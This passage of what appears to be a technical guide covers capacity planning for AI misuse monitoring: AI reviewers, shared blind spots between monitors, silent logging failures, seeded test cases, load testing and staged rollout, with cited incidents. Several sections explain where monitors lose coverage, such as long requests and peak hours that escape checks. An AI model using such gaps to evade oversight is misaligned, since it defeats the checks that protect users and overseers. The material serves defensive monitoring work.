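### Can AI reviewers remove the bottleneck?

AI reviewers could remove much of the bottleneck. If a model closed 70% of the 600 cases an hour, the remaining 180 would go to human reviewers, and the original team of 40 could handle them. The model could start work in minutes, and disturbing material wouldn't harm it.

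An AI reviewer would need chips during the busiest days of the launch, but probably not very many. At 100,000 tokens per case, reviewing 600 cases an hour takes a million tokens a minute. By comparison, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ended with a limit of 400 million tokens a minute. The load would be substantial if each case included a long agent transcript. At five million tokens per case, the reviewer would need 50 million tokens a minute. The company should reserve chips for this work, because a shared pool that prioritizes paying users could halt reviews just as cases peak. An outage could also disable the product, its monitors and the AI reviewer at the same time.

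Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. If another Claude model reviewed the cases, disguised misuse that got past the classifier might also get past the reviewer. Suppose a first monitor misses 100 harmful exchanges and a second model searches the unflagged traffic for them. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's and it catches 90% of misuse, it would miss ten, but if it has similar blind spots, it might catch only 20 and miss 80. A reviewer with similar blind spots could also wrongly close a case raised by a user report or an account's history.

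Redwood Research proposes using a varied set of monitors, which would reduce this risk. Some could use a different underlying model, or be given only the question, only the answer, or a paraphrase of the text. However, a monitor that is given less of the exchange is also worse at detecting misuse.

People can use the time the AI reviewer saves them to check its work. In the example, the team has 60 reviews an hour to spare, enough to re-examine one in seven of the 420 cases the model closes each hour. If the model wrongly closed 1% of those cases, people would find about 29 of the mistakes during the two-day surge. That is enough to reveal the problem, though the remaining 170 or so would go uncorrected until the company reopened the closed cases.

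## Finding monitoring failures that raise no alarm

When alerts fall after a launch, either fewer people are misusing the model or the monitors are checking less of its traffic, and the alert count doesn't show which. A company that mistakes a monitoring failure for good behaviour won't call in its reserve reviewers or switch to a degraded mode, because its staff don't know the monitors are overloaded.

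Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day and its monitors return verdicts on 99.2 million, leaving 800,000 unchecked. At the earlier rate of 48 escalations per million, the monitors would produce about 4,762 escalations instead of the 4,800 expected with full coverage. Random variation typically moves a daily count of that size by about 69, so a drop of 38 would not stand out. Even if traffic and the amount of misuse never changed, the cumulative shortfall would take about two weeks to reach twice the typical random variation in the total.

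At a launch, the number of requests and the share that monitors check both change. The earlier launch forecast works out at 14,400 escalations a day. If overloaded monitors skip a third of the requests, reviewers still receive 9,600 escalations a day, twice as many as before the launch, so the system would appear to staff to be catching more misuse.

These figures assume the unchecked requests resemble the rest, but during overload long requests tend to go unchecked first, because they take the most time to check and are the most likely to exceed a timeout or size limit. Suppose the longest 1% of requests produce 100 of the 4,800 escalations but half of the day's 100 serious cases. If all 800,000 unchecked requests are among that longest million, monitoring misses 80 escalations, including 40 serious ones. That is 40% of the day's serious cases, even though coverage is still 99.2% and escalations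 fall by less than 2%.

Gaps at peak times have a similar effect. If the 800,000 unchecked requests all arrive in the busiest hour, along with 5.2 million checked ones, an attacker who picks that hour has a 13% chance of avoiding the check on each request, compared with 0.8% over the whole day.

### How overload stays hidden

A full buffer can discard records while the system still reports that it is healthy. Elastic, which makes log collection and search software, has documented two faults of this kind. In one, from October 2026, its collector drops a whole batch of records after sending one that is too large for the database. Elastic notes that this mostly happens with very large documents, but smaller events in the same batch are lost too. The collector's status may change to "Degraded", but it returns to "Healthy" after the next successful request. In the other, from August, the database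 rejected records from Google Cloud while the status stayed "Healthy". No backlog appeared because the collector had already acknowledged the messages, and the only visible symptom was a lack of new records in searches. Neither fault needs a traffic surge, but a long agent transcript could be lost in the same way.

Monitoring software can record a timeout as a safe verdict. A programmer might set each result to "not flagged" before calling the classifier and change it only if the classifier flags the content. If the classifier times out, the result stays "not flagged". Azure's filter does attach an error to unfiltered answers, but a dashboard that counts only success codes would still count them as checked.

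Some logging software automatically lowers its sampling rate when volume rises. Microsoft's *Application Insights sampling* describes this as the default in some of the company's tools for collecting data from running applications. *Finding Lost Events in Azure Application Insights* (2017) traces an apparent fall in events to a drop in the sampling rate from 100% to about 30%. Each stored event included the number of real events it represented, and multiplying by that number restored the true trend. The same correction would fix a chart of misuse, but the other 70% or so of exchanges would still be unread. If volume exceeds the service's limits, the service starts dropping data, and Microsoft's *Sampling in Application Insights* warns that telemetry then "goes totally out of control".

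Old results can also be mistaken for current ones. An analysis of account histories that should run every hour might take five hours under load, and a dashboard that shows the latest result without a timestamp would still look normal. Something similar happened before the North American blackout of August 2003, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed silently and the control-room operators didn't know their information was out of date. The Register (2004) reports that they trusted their systems so much that they discounted phone calls warning of worsening conditions on the grid.

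Average review times can look healthy while old cases pile up, because a case that nobody has opened has no closing time to include.

A company can also shrink the queue by sending fewer cases to it, as U.S. Bank did with its alert cap, or by closing cases unread. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Meta began closing some user reports automatically to reduce its reviewers' load, while keeping potentially high-risk reports open. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that these policies were still in force in May 2023, when Meta automatically closed a user's appeal about a post denying the Holocaust. Automatic closing shortens the backlog and lowers the average closing time, so the usual charts improve even as review gets worse. The board asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all of these policies, and Meta accepted the recommendation in its response,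 *Holocaust Denial Post*. An AI company that closes cases automatically during a launch should set an end date for the rule when introducing it.

The status dashboard may depend on the pipeline that has failed. If monitors send their error reports through the same overloaded log system, the reports are lost along with the other records. A chart that draws missing data as zero would then show zero errors.

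### Microsoft's lost security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the logs that its cloud customers use to detect suspicious sign-ins and network traffic. Engineers caused the loss when they changed the agent, a program that uploads log records, to address a limit in the logging service. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the parts of the agent that sent records gradually locked up if it received a rapid series of new upload addresses while it was still sending records to the first one.

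The rest of the agent kept collecting records and saving them in a local cache, so a check that it was running and gathering data would have passed. When the cache filled up, the agent overwrote the oldest records. Restarting it uploaded whatever the cache still held, but nobody could recover the overwritten records. Microsoft pointed out in a notice quoted by Business Insider that customers' own services stayed up.

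The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*. By 19 September, Microsoft had a temporary workaround (restarting the agents or servers), but logs from some services remained incomplete until 3 October. Microsoft vice president John Sheehan told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back the change and contacted all affected customers, but security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and heard nothing from Microsoft. Microsoft acknowledged that detection took a few days, but neither Mitiga nor Digitpatrox identifies the signal that revealed the fault, so the incident is better evidence of how long a silent loss can last than of how to find one.

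A local cache also limits how long a failure can go unnoticed before records are lost. If it holds 24 hours of ordinary traffic and staff restart the agent after 60 hours, the first 36 hours of records are lost. If a launch has doubled the traffic, the cache holds only 12 hours and the company loses the first 48.

Microsoft charged some customers too little because the fault had caused Azure Trusted Signing, a service for digitally signing software, to lose some of the records it used for billing. The bills were based on the logs that had failed, so they couldn't provide a useful second count of how much customers used the service, as bills sometimes can.

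In a later failure at Microsoft, some sign-in events did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that alerts customers to suspicious activity, from 17 February to 17 November 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November and disclosed the gap in March 2026. The missing events were available throughout in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so regularly comparing the two systems could have exposed the gap early. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) argues that either the pipeline lacked adequate monitoring or nobody acted on what the monitoring showed. The article also warns that the product uses past data to determine what behaviour is normal, so nine months of incomplete records could distort its alerts even after the fix. Misuse monitoring that compares an account's activity with its history would have the same problem.

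These were software faults, but overload can destroy logs on a similar scale. In November 2024, a blank configuration file at Cloudflare triggered a failsafe that forwarded logs for every customer, not just those who had asked for them. This created about 40 times the usual number of buffers. Engineers corrected the file in under five minutes, but by then the buffering system was so overloaded that it needed a full restart. Over about three and a half hours, the company lost roughly 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers. The buffering system had protections against this kind of overload, but nobody had configured them (Cloudflare, 2024).

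### What Linux does when its audit queue is full

On Linux, the operating system on most servers, administrators choose how visible such a loss will be. The audit system keeps records of security events in a queue until a separate program saves them. The queue holds 64 records by default. When it is full, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can wait for space, by default for up to 60 seconds. If the queue is still full, the kernel's response depends on a setting with three values. *AUDIT_SET_FAILURE(3)* (Grubb, 2015) describes these values, which are shown here with equivalents for misuse monitoring.

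| Setting | What the kernel does | Equivalent for misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0, silent | Skips the record, reports nothing and continues | Answer the request unchecked and keep no note of it |
| 1, log (default) | Writes to the system's message log and continues | Answer the request unchecked and raise an alert |
| 2, panic | Halts the machine | Refuse requests until monitoring recovers |

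The Linux manual page *auditctl(8)* advises that secure environments will probably want the third setting. Like failing closed, this setting gives anyone who can flood the queue a way to stop the service. A company that can't accept that risk could still rule out the silent setting, since an alert takes almost no computing power. Linux also counts the records it discards when the queue overflows. Every buffer in a monitoring pipeline should have a counter like this, and a program outside the pipeline should read it regularly.

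### Matching requests with verdicts

The most direct way to find unchecked traffic is to compare the requests the model answered with the verdicts the monitors completed. The gateway gives each request an ID, and the monitor stores that ID with an outcome, such as "safe", "flagged" or "timed out". In the opening example, the comparison might produce these totals:

| Outcome | Requests | Source of the figure |
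|---|---|---|
| Completed verdict | 99,200,000 | The monitor's results |
| Timed out and answered anyway | 500,000 | The monitor's error records |
| Discarded from a full buffer | 180,000 | The buffer's counter of lost records |
| No trace after the gateway | 120,000 | Gateway IDs with no matching record |

The company needs to match individual request IDs to verdicts, because totals can agree by accident. If the monitors missed 800,000 of 100 million requests but retries caused them to check another 800,000 twice, they would still record 100 million verdicts.

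A real-time monitor should produce its verdict before the user gets the answer, so the company can compare answers with verdicts every few minutes. An offline monitor with a 24-hour limit needs a second comparison after the limit has passed, or ordinary delays will look like missing verdicts. Each verdict should also include the time and the monitor version, so that staff can spot old results or an unannounced switch to a weaker classifier.

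A single daily coverage percentage would hide gaps in long or peak-time sessions, so the company should calculate coverage by hour, region, customer type and session length, and by tokens as well as requests. If the monitors miss 0.8% of requests, and those requests are agent transcripts 20 times the average length, the monitors have missed 16% of the text.

This comparison needs little storage, about ten gigabytes for a day's IDs and outcomes at 100 bytes per request. It doesn't require the text of any conversation, so it could work even when customers keep the content in their own storage. But it covers only traffic that passes through the gateway. Requests that take a separate route to the model, like the one for Anthropic's contractor chats, could be missing from both lists.

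### Old cases and missing data

The age of the oldest open case reveals delays that an average hides. For one of its disk-queue errors, rsyslog, a maker of logging software, similarly advises recording both the number of items in the queue and the time of the oldest one. A misuse team should track the oldest case's age separately for each level of severity, since each has its own deadline. This measure excludes cases that have left the queue unread, so dropping or automatically closing the oldest cases makes it look better. The company therefore also has to count cases by how they left the queue.

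Most alarms go off when a number gets too high, so they stay silent if the numbers stop arriving. A missing-data alarm goes off when expected records fail to appear. FirstEnergy had no such check in 2003, and the investigation report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* found that the company ran no periodic diagnostics on its alarm software. When two servers later failed, their failure would not have directly alerted the support staff that the alarms had already stopped. Even if the staff had told the operators about the servers and tested everything after restarting them, they would have been unaware of the alarm failure for at least 40 minutes.

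Each source of data needs its own alarm. In January 2026, one of the background tasks that deliver Microsoft 365 data to WatchGuard's security monitoring service stopped working correctly. Normal monitoring did not return for more than 56 hours, according to the company's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026). Only some detections failed, and Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, so an alarm triggered only by a total loss of data would not have gone off. Each alarm should also compare the number of incoming records with current traffic, because a monitoring system that loses half its records on a launch day could still receive more than it does on an ordinary day.

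The alarm has to reach staff by a route that doesn't use the monitored pipeline. During Microsoft's 2024 log loss, customers who had set up alerts based on the affected logs may not have received those alerts. A company could have its gateway send request counts over a separate connection to a small program on other servers. The program would page an engineer if the counts didn't match or didn't arrive.

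FirstEnergy's operators received independent warnings by phone but believed their screens instead. An AI company should decide in advance that when two sources disagree, staff will treat monitoring as failed until someone explains the difference.

### Seeded test cases

Matching IDs shows that a monitor returned a verdict, but not that the verdict was right or that anyone acted on it. A seeded test case, which is a harmless known example placed in live traffic, can check the whole path from the first classifier to the reviewer's queue and the block on the account. Security researchers at Datadog found a gap in a similar way in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, when changes to some agent settings did not produce the expected log entries. Datadog's *Copilot Studio logging gaps* reports that after a repair, two of the four event types they had reported to Microsoft again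 stopped being logged consistently, so a company needs to keep running its tests after a problem is fixed.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean result proves. If monitoring misses a share p of cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. It would need 3,000 cases with no misses to be equally confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

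In the opening example, if the company spread 300 test cases evenly across the traffic, there would be a 91% chance that at least one went unchecked. These cases work better than the 4,800 real escalations for finding failures because the company knows how many alerts they should produce. To find failures in the pipeline, it should use cases that a working classifier reliably catches, so that a miss points to a fault elsewhere. It can measure recall with a separate set of harder cases.

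Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. If the company sends its 300 cases in ten batches and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, it has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. If it spreads the cases over the day, it sends one about every five minutes and would detect a total failure quickly. But only about a dozen cases would fall in the busiest hour, so the upper bound for that hour would be about 22%. To support a bound of 1% at peak load, the company has to send 300 cases during the peak.

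The test cases also need to vary in length. If the monitors skip 80% of the longest requests, short test cases will all succeed, but five long ones will almost certainly expose the problem.

Testing human review uses reviewers' time, which may be scarce during a launch. At ten minutes each, 300 test cases a day would take 50 hours. The company could remove most of them when they reach the review queue and let reviewers decide only 30, but even if reviewers missed none of those, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Each test case needs a marker that prevents a reviewer's decision from leading to a real police report. Classifiers and reviewers must not have access to the marker, or they could recognise the tests.

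Even a perfect result applies only to misuse that resembles the test cases. Engineers may have trained the classifier on similar examples, and reviewers may learn to recognise the test accounts. Real attackers change their wording when a request fails, divide their work among accounts or spread it over weeks. A company can make the test cases more realistic by basing them on recent incidents, replacing them often and giving some test accounts a long, ordinary history. But the 1% figure is still an estimate for known kinds of misuse, and a new jailbreak could get past the monitors every time.

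### Publishing coverage

Companies can publish their monitoring coverage, as OpenAI did in March 2026. It reported that it was using its most powerful models to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misaligned behaviour. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to cover that too. It also reported that more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

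The figure covers OpenAI's own coding agents, not its customers, whose traffic is harder to forecast. Like any overall percentage, it can also mislead, because unusual setups may carry more risk than their share of traffic suggests. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported. That is some evidence of recall, although employees are most likely to report the behaviour that is easiest to notice.

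A company could publish the same kind of figure for misuse monitoring of customer traffic, along with the lowest hourly coverage and the age of the oldest open case. Attackers would learn very little from these numbers about how to get past a classifier. Publishing the exact hours or types of session with low coverage would be riskier, so the company could give those details to an outside auditor instead.

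## Testing monitoring capacity before release

A load test checks a capacity forecast by sending the monitoring system as much work as the launch is expected to bring and measuring how it performs. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* explains that engineers can rarely predict from first principles how a service will react to overload, so Google requires load tests for most launches. One Google service wrote debugging information whenever another system failed to answer in time. Writing this information took more computing power than handling a normal answer, so each timeout slowed the service further and caused more timeouts, until it stopped completely. A misuse monitor that saves a detailed error report for every timeout could fail in the same way.

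### What existing reviews cover

Existing guidance mostly treats throughput and safeguard strength separately. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers throughput with an estimate of the launch "spike", a load test, an end-to-end test and the capacity of each datacentre. It also includes "monitoring the monitoring", but no measure of how often a safeguard catches misuse.

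Google also uses production readiness reviews, in which reliability engineers examine a service before they take over its operation. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* lists capacity planning, monitoring and emergency response among the subjects, so these reviews cover throughput too, but not safeguard strength. In its basic form, the review happens after launch, which Google considers its main limitation. An AI company would have to hold it before release. These chapters come from *Site Reliability Engineering* and describe older practice. Google has since published a completely rewritten edition of the book.

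The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on safeguard strength. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: state the requirements, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The evidence it suggests includes red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. A company could add a capacity requirement at the first step, for example that its monitors must check every request at the forecast peak.

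*Misuse-Resilience Testing*, from the American research organisation RAND, recommends checking that a system survives server crashes and network outages, lists tools for generating load and causing faults, and describes how to score a model's responses to adversarial prompts. But it sets no throughput target for misuse monitors and doesn't recommend scoring responses under load.

The two kinds of test should be combined because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, safeguard results can depend on how closely the test matches real conditions, including rate limits and latency. A red team that attacks an idle system learns how strong the classifiers are when they have time to finish. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several risk-management practices. AISI plans to develop best practice with companies but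 does not seek to mandate requirements. For now, a company that wants a combined test has to design its own.

### Setting the target and building the traffic

Before anyone sees a test result, the company writes down its traffic forecast and the coverage, recall and time to action it requires. *Creating a Production Launch Plan* (Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito, 2019) recommends separate traffic estimates for the first 24 to 48 hours, the first week, the first month and the following 6 to 12 months. The first estimate needs the most care because the company has no time to correct it. Some Google products had launch spikes up to 15 times the initial estimate, so the test also has to cover traffic well beyond the forecast.

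The company then replays representative traffic through the whole pipeline, from the gateway to the enforcement tools. Requests recorded at an earlier launch are more realistic than invented ones. The new model should generate the answers during the test, because monitors check answers too and the new model's may be longer than its predecessor's.

In a dark launch, the company copies some live requests to the new model and discards the answers before users see them. The monitors can still check those answers. But the requests come from people using the old model, so the company needs to add long agent tasks and attacks from its red team. It also has to leave out requests from customers whose contracts forbid this use.

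If the forecast peak is 15,000 requests a second, a full day's test at that rate would require the model to write 1.3 billion answers. Replaying recorded exchanges to the monitors takes much less compute, but it can't test probes, which work only while the model is running. The company could run the complete pipeline for two hours and then send recorded exchanges to the offline monitor for the rest of the day.

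The replay program has to send requests on schedule even when earlier ones are still unanswered. If it waits for each reply before sending the next request, it slows down whenever the monitors do and never overloads them.

### Up to the peak and beyond

Engineers raise the load in steps until something fails. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* advises testing each component separately because their limits differ. When overloaded, a good component rejects the excess and keeps completing work at about the same rate, while a fragile one crashes or returns mostly errors. Google also suggests testing both a gradual increase and a sudden jump. Caches have time to fill during a gradual increase, so that test alone can overstate how much load the system could handle just after an announcement.

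At each step, the company should measure coverage and recall as well as latency, because a monitor may be fast only because it is skipping checks. The table shows results for a hypothetical monitor with a hidden fault. The last column multiplies coverage by recall, assuming that misuse is equally common in checked and unchecked requests.

| Load, as a share of forecast peak | Average time to a verdict | Coverage | Recall on checked requests | Share of all misuse detected |
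|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 ms | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 140 ms | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 150% | 210 ms | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 200% | 85 ms | 83% | 90% | 75% |

The monitor is fastest at the highest load because it has stopped checking the longest exchanges and sends some of the others to a weaker classifier. An engineer who looked only at latency would think the monitor had performed best in the last step. To measure recall, the company can include 300 known harmful exchanges in each step. At 95% recall, the typical random error is then about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop to 90%.

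The company then holds the load at the forecast peak, because some faults take hours to appear. Suppose the offline monitor falls behind by 500 records a second and its queue has room for 30 million. The system does not lose records until the queue fills, after almost 17 hours, so a one-hour test would find no losses. The offline part of the test should therefore last as long as the expected surge.

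### Losing a region or a dependency

While the load is still at its peak, engineers disconnect one region. With three equal regions, each normally carries a third of the traffic. When one fails, each of the other two carries half, so their load rises by half. To stay under 80% afterwards, their normal peak utilisation u must satisfy:

u × 3/2 < 80%, so u < 53%

For N equal regions, peak load should use at most 80% × (N − 1)/N of total monitoring capacity, which is 40% for two regions, 60% for four and 64% for five. If the forecast peak is 15,000 requests a second, a company needs capacity for about 28,100 checks a second with three regions, or about 23,400 with five.

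Regions need more spare capacity when they carry unequal shares of traffic. If one region carries half the traffic, its failure doubles the load on the others, so the limit falls to 40%. The 80% target leaves some room for error, because traffic can exceed the forecast by an eighth before the surviving regions reach 90%, where the example overload policy takes effect.

Google's rule of thumb is less strict. If a service needs three deployments to handle its peak load, Google advises keeping four or five, so that one or two can fail. The remaining three could then be running at full capacity. A company that wants to stay under 80% of capacity needs four deployments still working after a failure, which means starting with five to withstand one failure or six to withstand two.

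Engineers should also disconnect the monitors in one region while the model there keeps answering. This tests whether monitors in other regions can take over the checks or answers go out unchecked.

A dependency that never replies can do more damage than one that returns an error. Google gives the example of a service that can work on 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so it normally uses only a tenth of its capacity. If 5% of requests hang for 100 seconds before timing out, they take up nearly all the capacity and about 80% of all requests fail. A real-time monitor could fail in the same way if its database of account histories stopped replying. The test should therefore include dependencies that stop replying as well as ones that return errors.

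### Degraded mode, recovery and human review

Engineers next force the system into its degraded mode, once by hand and once by raising the load until it switches automatically. The red team attacks while the mode is active, and the company records recall in degraded mode separately.

After the surge stops, engineers time the recovery. Google suggests checking whether a component can leave degraded mode without human help and how far the load must fall before it stabilises. The replay should include retries, because they can cause a metastable failure that continues after traffic returns to normal.

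Engineers can compare the measured recovery time with the calculated one. If the backlog from the earlier two-hour peak takes nine hours to clear instead of five, something, perhaps retries or duplicate checks, is using nearly half of the spare capacity.

The last step is a rehearsal of human review, using the real tools and the people who will work during the launch. In the earlier example, ordinary traffic produces 200 cases an hour and the launch is expected to produce 600 in total, so the company adds 400 test cases an hour to the ordinary ones. The 67 reviewers should complete 402 an hour, so after eight hours about 1,600 cases should be waiting, and a new case should wait about four hours. If the queue is much longer, the reviewers are slower than the company assumed.

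The company could call in its reserve reviewers without warning on a weekend and time how long they take to close their first case. Some cases should have known answers, to show whether accuracy falls as the queue grows. Others should involve test accounts that staff actually ban, so the company can measure how long the whole process takes, including the ban. An eight-hour test is too short to show how reviewers make decisions when they are tired on the second day of a surge.

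### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

A test can miss a fault that appears only at full scale. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours because of a new telemetry service, a program that collects data about how other systems are working. OpenAI's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, explains that the company runs hundreds of clusters of machines with Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, which does the work for users.

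OpenAI added the telemetry service to measure the control planes. A configuration mistake made every machine send its control plane resource-intensive requests, which took more work to process in larger clusters. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A cluster 50 times the size of the test cluster would then have 2,500 times the load.

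Engineers had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problems, because the fault affected only clusters above a certain size. They had also checked the service's processor and memory use in every cluster, but not the load it put on the control planes.

Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a kind of address book, which depended on the control plane. Each machine cached recent addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes, so services kept working for a while after the control planes failed. This hid the damage, and the rollout continued.

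OpenAI identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., just as customers began to notice minor problems, but the last cluster did not recover until 7:38. Engineers needed the control planes to remove the telemetry service, but the control planes were too overloaded to respond. To regain access, they had to shrink the clusters, block new requests to the control planes and add servers. Some clusters needed further repairs because many services tried to download resources at the same time. OpenAI promised to give engineers a way to reach the control planes in an emergency, and to deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems caught them.

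The work of misuse monitoring, which the postmortem doesn't mention, can also grow faster than traffic. A program that compares every flagged account with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 accounts and 4.5 million for 3,000. Engineers should therefore test at several sizes and measure the load on every shared system. If doubling the size more than doubles the load on any system, they can't predict the load at full size by scaling up the result of a small test. They should also run each test until the caches have expired, and practise switching off a faulty monitor while its control system is overloaded.

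### The acceptance record

A company can summarise the results on one page. The record should be short because, in Google's experience, engineers tend to bypass processes they find too burdensome. Warner and colleagues recommend recording who made each decision and why, and having one person carry out an action and another verify it. The example below is for a hypothetical model that could help with fraud but not with mass harm.

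| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 15,000 requests a second at peak, and 600 escalations an hour for 48 hours |
| Tested load | Complete pipeline: 15,000 requests a second for two hours, 30,000 for 20 minutes, and 15,000 with one of three regions disconnected. Offline monitor: 15,000 a second for 48 hours |
| Coverage | 100% at every tested load, including the longest 1% of exchanges |
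| Recall in normal mode | 95% (285 of 300 known cases) |
| Recall in degraded mode | 80% for requests that go to the lighter monitor (240 of 300) |
| Time to action | Urgent cases: 4 minutes to pause the account, 50 minutes to decide. Others: up to 24 hours, calculated from an eight-hour rehearsal |
| Recovery time | 25 minutes to leave degraded mode without help, 5 hours to clear the offline backlog |
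| Untested assumptions | Users will retry as often as at the last launch. New jailbreaks will resemble the red team's. Reviewers will stay accurate on the second day |
| Who may accept an exception | The head of safeguards, who has no launch target to meet, in writing and for at most seven days |

An exception should name the failed requirement, the temporary protection that replaces it and the date by which the company will repeat the test. Staff can use the untested assumptions to decide what to watch in the first hours after release.

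Small updates may not need the full procedure. Google used a much shorter checklist for launches that added no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10%. An AI company could use a shorter checklist too, unless the update changes a monitor or makes the model's answers longer or more likely to be flagged.

### How a weak test can pass

A load test can understate the demands of a launch if its traffic is easier to monitor than real traffic. Suppose the company replays 15,000 chats a second, as forecast, but they average 500 tokens while launch traffic averages 2,000. The monitors then process only a quarter as much text in the test as they would at launch. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a Calendar outage that followed plenty of testing, none of which took the same path as real use. An auditor could compare the test traffic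 with traffic from the last launch on the length of exchanges, the share flagged by the classifiers and the share of answers that came from a cache.

A rehearsal can also overstate capacity if managers hold back the ordinary cases. The 67 reviewers then receive only the 400 test cases an hour and finish them all. At launch, with ordinary cases arriving too, they would fall behind by 198 cases an hour. The auditor would notice that the ordinary queue had grown during the rehearsal, or that few ordinary cases had closed. The auditor could also compare the rehearsal's staff list with the rota for launch week to see whether the same people will be available.

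A company might pass a load test with chips borrowed from a research team for the day. Google warns engineers to stay within their committed resources during load tests, because spare computing power can disappear when another team starts a large job. The auditor should ask for proof that the company has reserved the same chips for monitoring for the whole launch period, then repeat part of the test without warning while other teams are busy.

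It is hard to tell from a single report whether a company repeated a test until it passed. If a faulty system passes one time in five, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An auditor needs the logs of every run and proof that the company set its forecast and requirements before the first run. AISI recommends that third parties gather evidence about safeguards or assess the developer's evidence. For a capacity test, an outside auditor could choose some of the harmful test cases and the hour they arrive, so the company couldn't tune its monitors to those cases or add reviewers for that hour.

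## Adjusting access to monitoring capacity after release

Testing before release can't show how many escalations real users will produce, so a company should admit users gradually and recalculate its limits as it learns more. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual first step, a partial and temporary deployment that engineers evaluate before going further. If the forecast is 200 million requests a day, opening the model to a random 1% of users should produce about two million requests on the first day, enough to show whether the escalation rate is closer to the expected 72 per million or the pre-launch 48.

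### How many requests monitoring can support

Each monitoring stage limits the number of requests the company can admit:

admitted requests ≤ target utilisation × stage capacity ÷ work per request

The company calculates this for every stage and applies the lowest result. The table shows a hypothetical service with the 67 reviewers from the earlier example.

| Stage | Capacity | Target utilisation | Work per request | Requests supported |
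|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | 12,000 checks a second | 80% | 2 checks | 4,800 a second |
| Offline monitor | 20 billion tokens an hour | 90% | 2,000 tokens | 216 million a day |
| Human review | 402 cases an hour | 90% | 72 cases per million requests | 121 million a day |

Forecast demand averages about 2,300 requests a second, so the classifiers could handle a peak of twice that, and the offline monitor could also cope. But at 90% utilisation the reviewers can take only 362 cases an hour, which corresponds to about 5 million requests an hour, or 121 million a day. So the company can admit only 60% of the forecast demand.

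In the earlier backlog calculation, 67 reviewers could keep the longest wait to 24 hours even if the company admitted everyone, but only because the surge ended after 48 hours. If it lasted three days, the longest wait would be 35 hours. A limit of 121 million requests a day keeps the queue short however long the demand lasts.

Several changes would raise or lower the limit:

| Change | Escalations per million | Requests supported per day | Share of demand |
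|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 121 million | 60% |
| A better classifier raises fewer false alarms | 48 | 181 million | 90% |
| The company has 112 reviewers on duty | 72 | 202 million | 100% |
| The company withholds a network-scanning tool | 45 | 191 million | 100% of the remaining 190 million |
| Cases take 15 minutes instead of 10 | 72 | 80 million | 40% |

The better classifier has to catch as much misuse as before. Simply raising the escalation threshold would hide cases, as U.S. Bank's alert cap did. Having 112 reviewers on duty around the clock instead of 67 would require about 135 more staff.

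The example assumes that the scanning tool appears in 5% of requests but causes 40% of escalations, so withholding it would save far more review time than turning away 5% of users at random. If its users sent the same number of ordinary requests instead, the reviewers would be at 94% utilisation, slightly over the target.

Adding capacity at one stage of monitoring can leave another stage as the limit. With 112 reviewers, the company could admit all 200 million requests. But if long agent tasks doubled the average request length to 4,000 tokens, the offline monitor could support only 108 million requests.

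### Ways to limit the load

A staged rollout or waitlist limits the number of users but not how much each one uses the model. Suppose 1.2 million users send 100 requests a day each, and the total of 120 million just fits within monitoring capacity. If they start sending 110 each, the total rises to 132 million with no new users. The company therefore also needs rate limits, preferably based on monitoring work rather than the number of requests.

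*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists other restrictions, including shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) and limits on tools and how independently a model can act. These restrictions change the work per request as well as the number of requests. Vetted access reduces the number of accounts.

Raising the rate limit on an existing model can have the same effect as a new release. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company allows more prompts per hour after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to stop a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and many people adopt them. Some use them to run a political destabilisation campaign and to steal trade secrets. In response, the company restores the old limit. A capacity gate should therefore apply to higher rate limits and new tools as well as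 new models.

### When to expand and when to restrict

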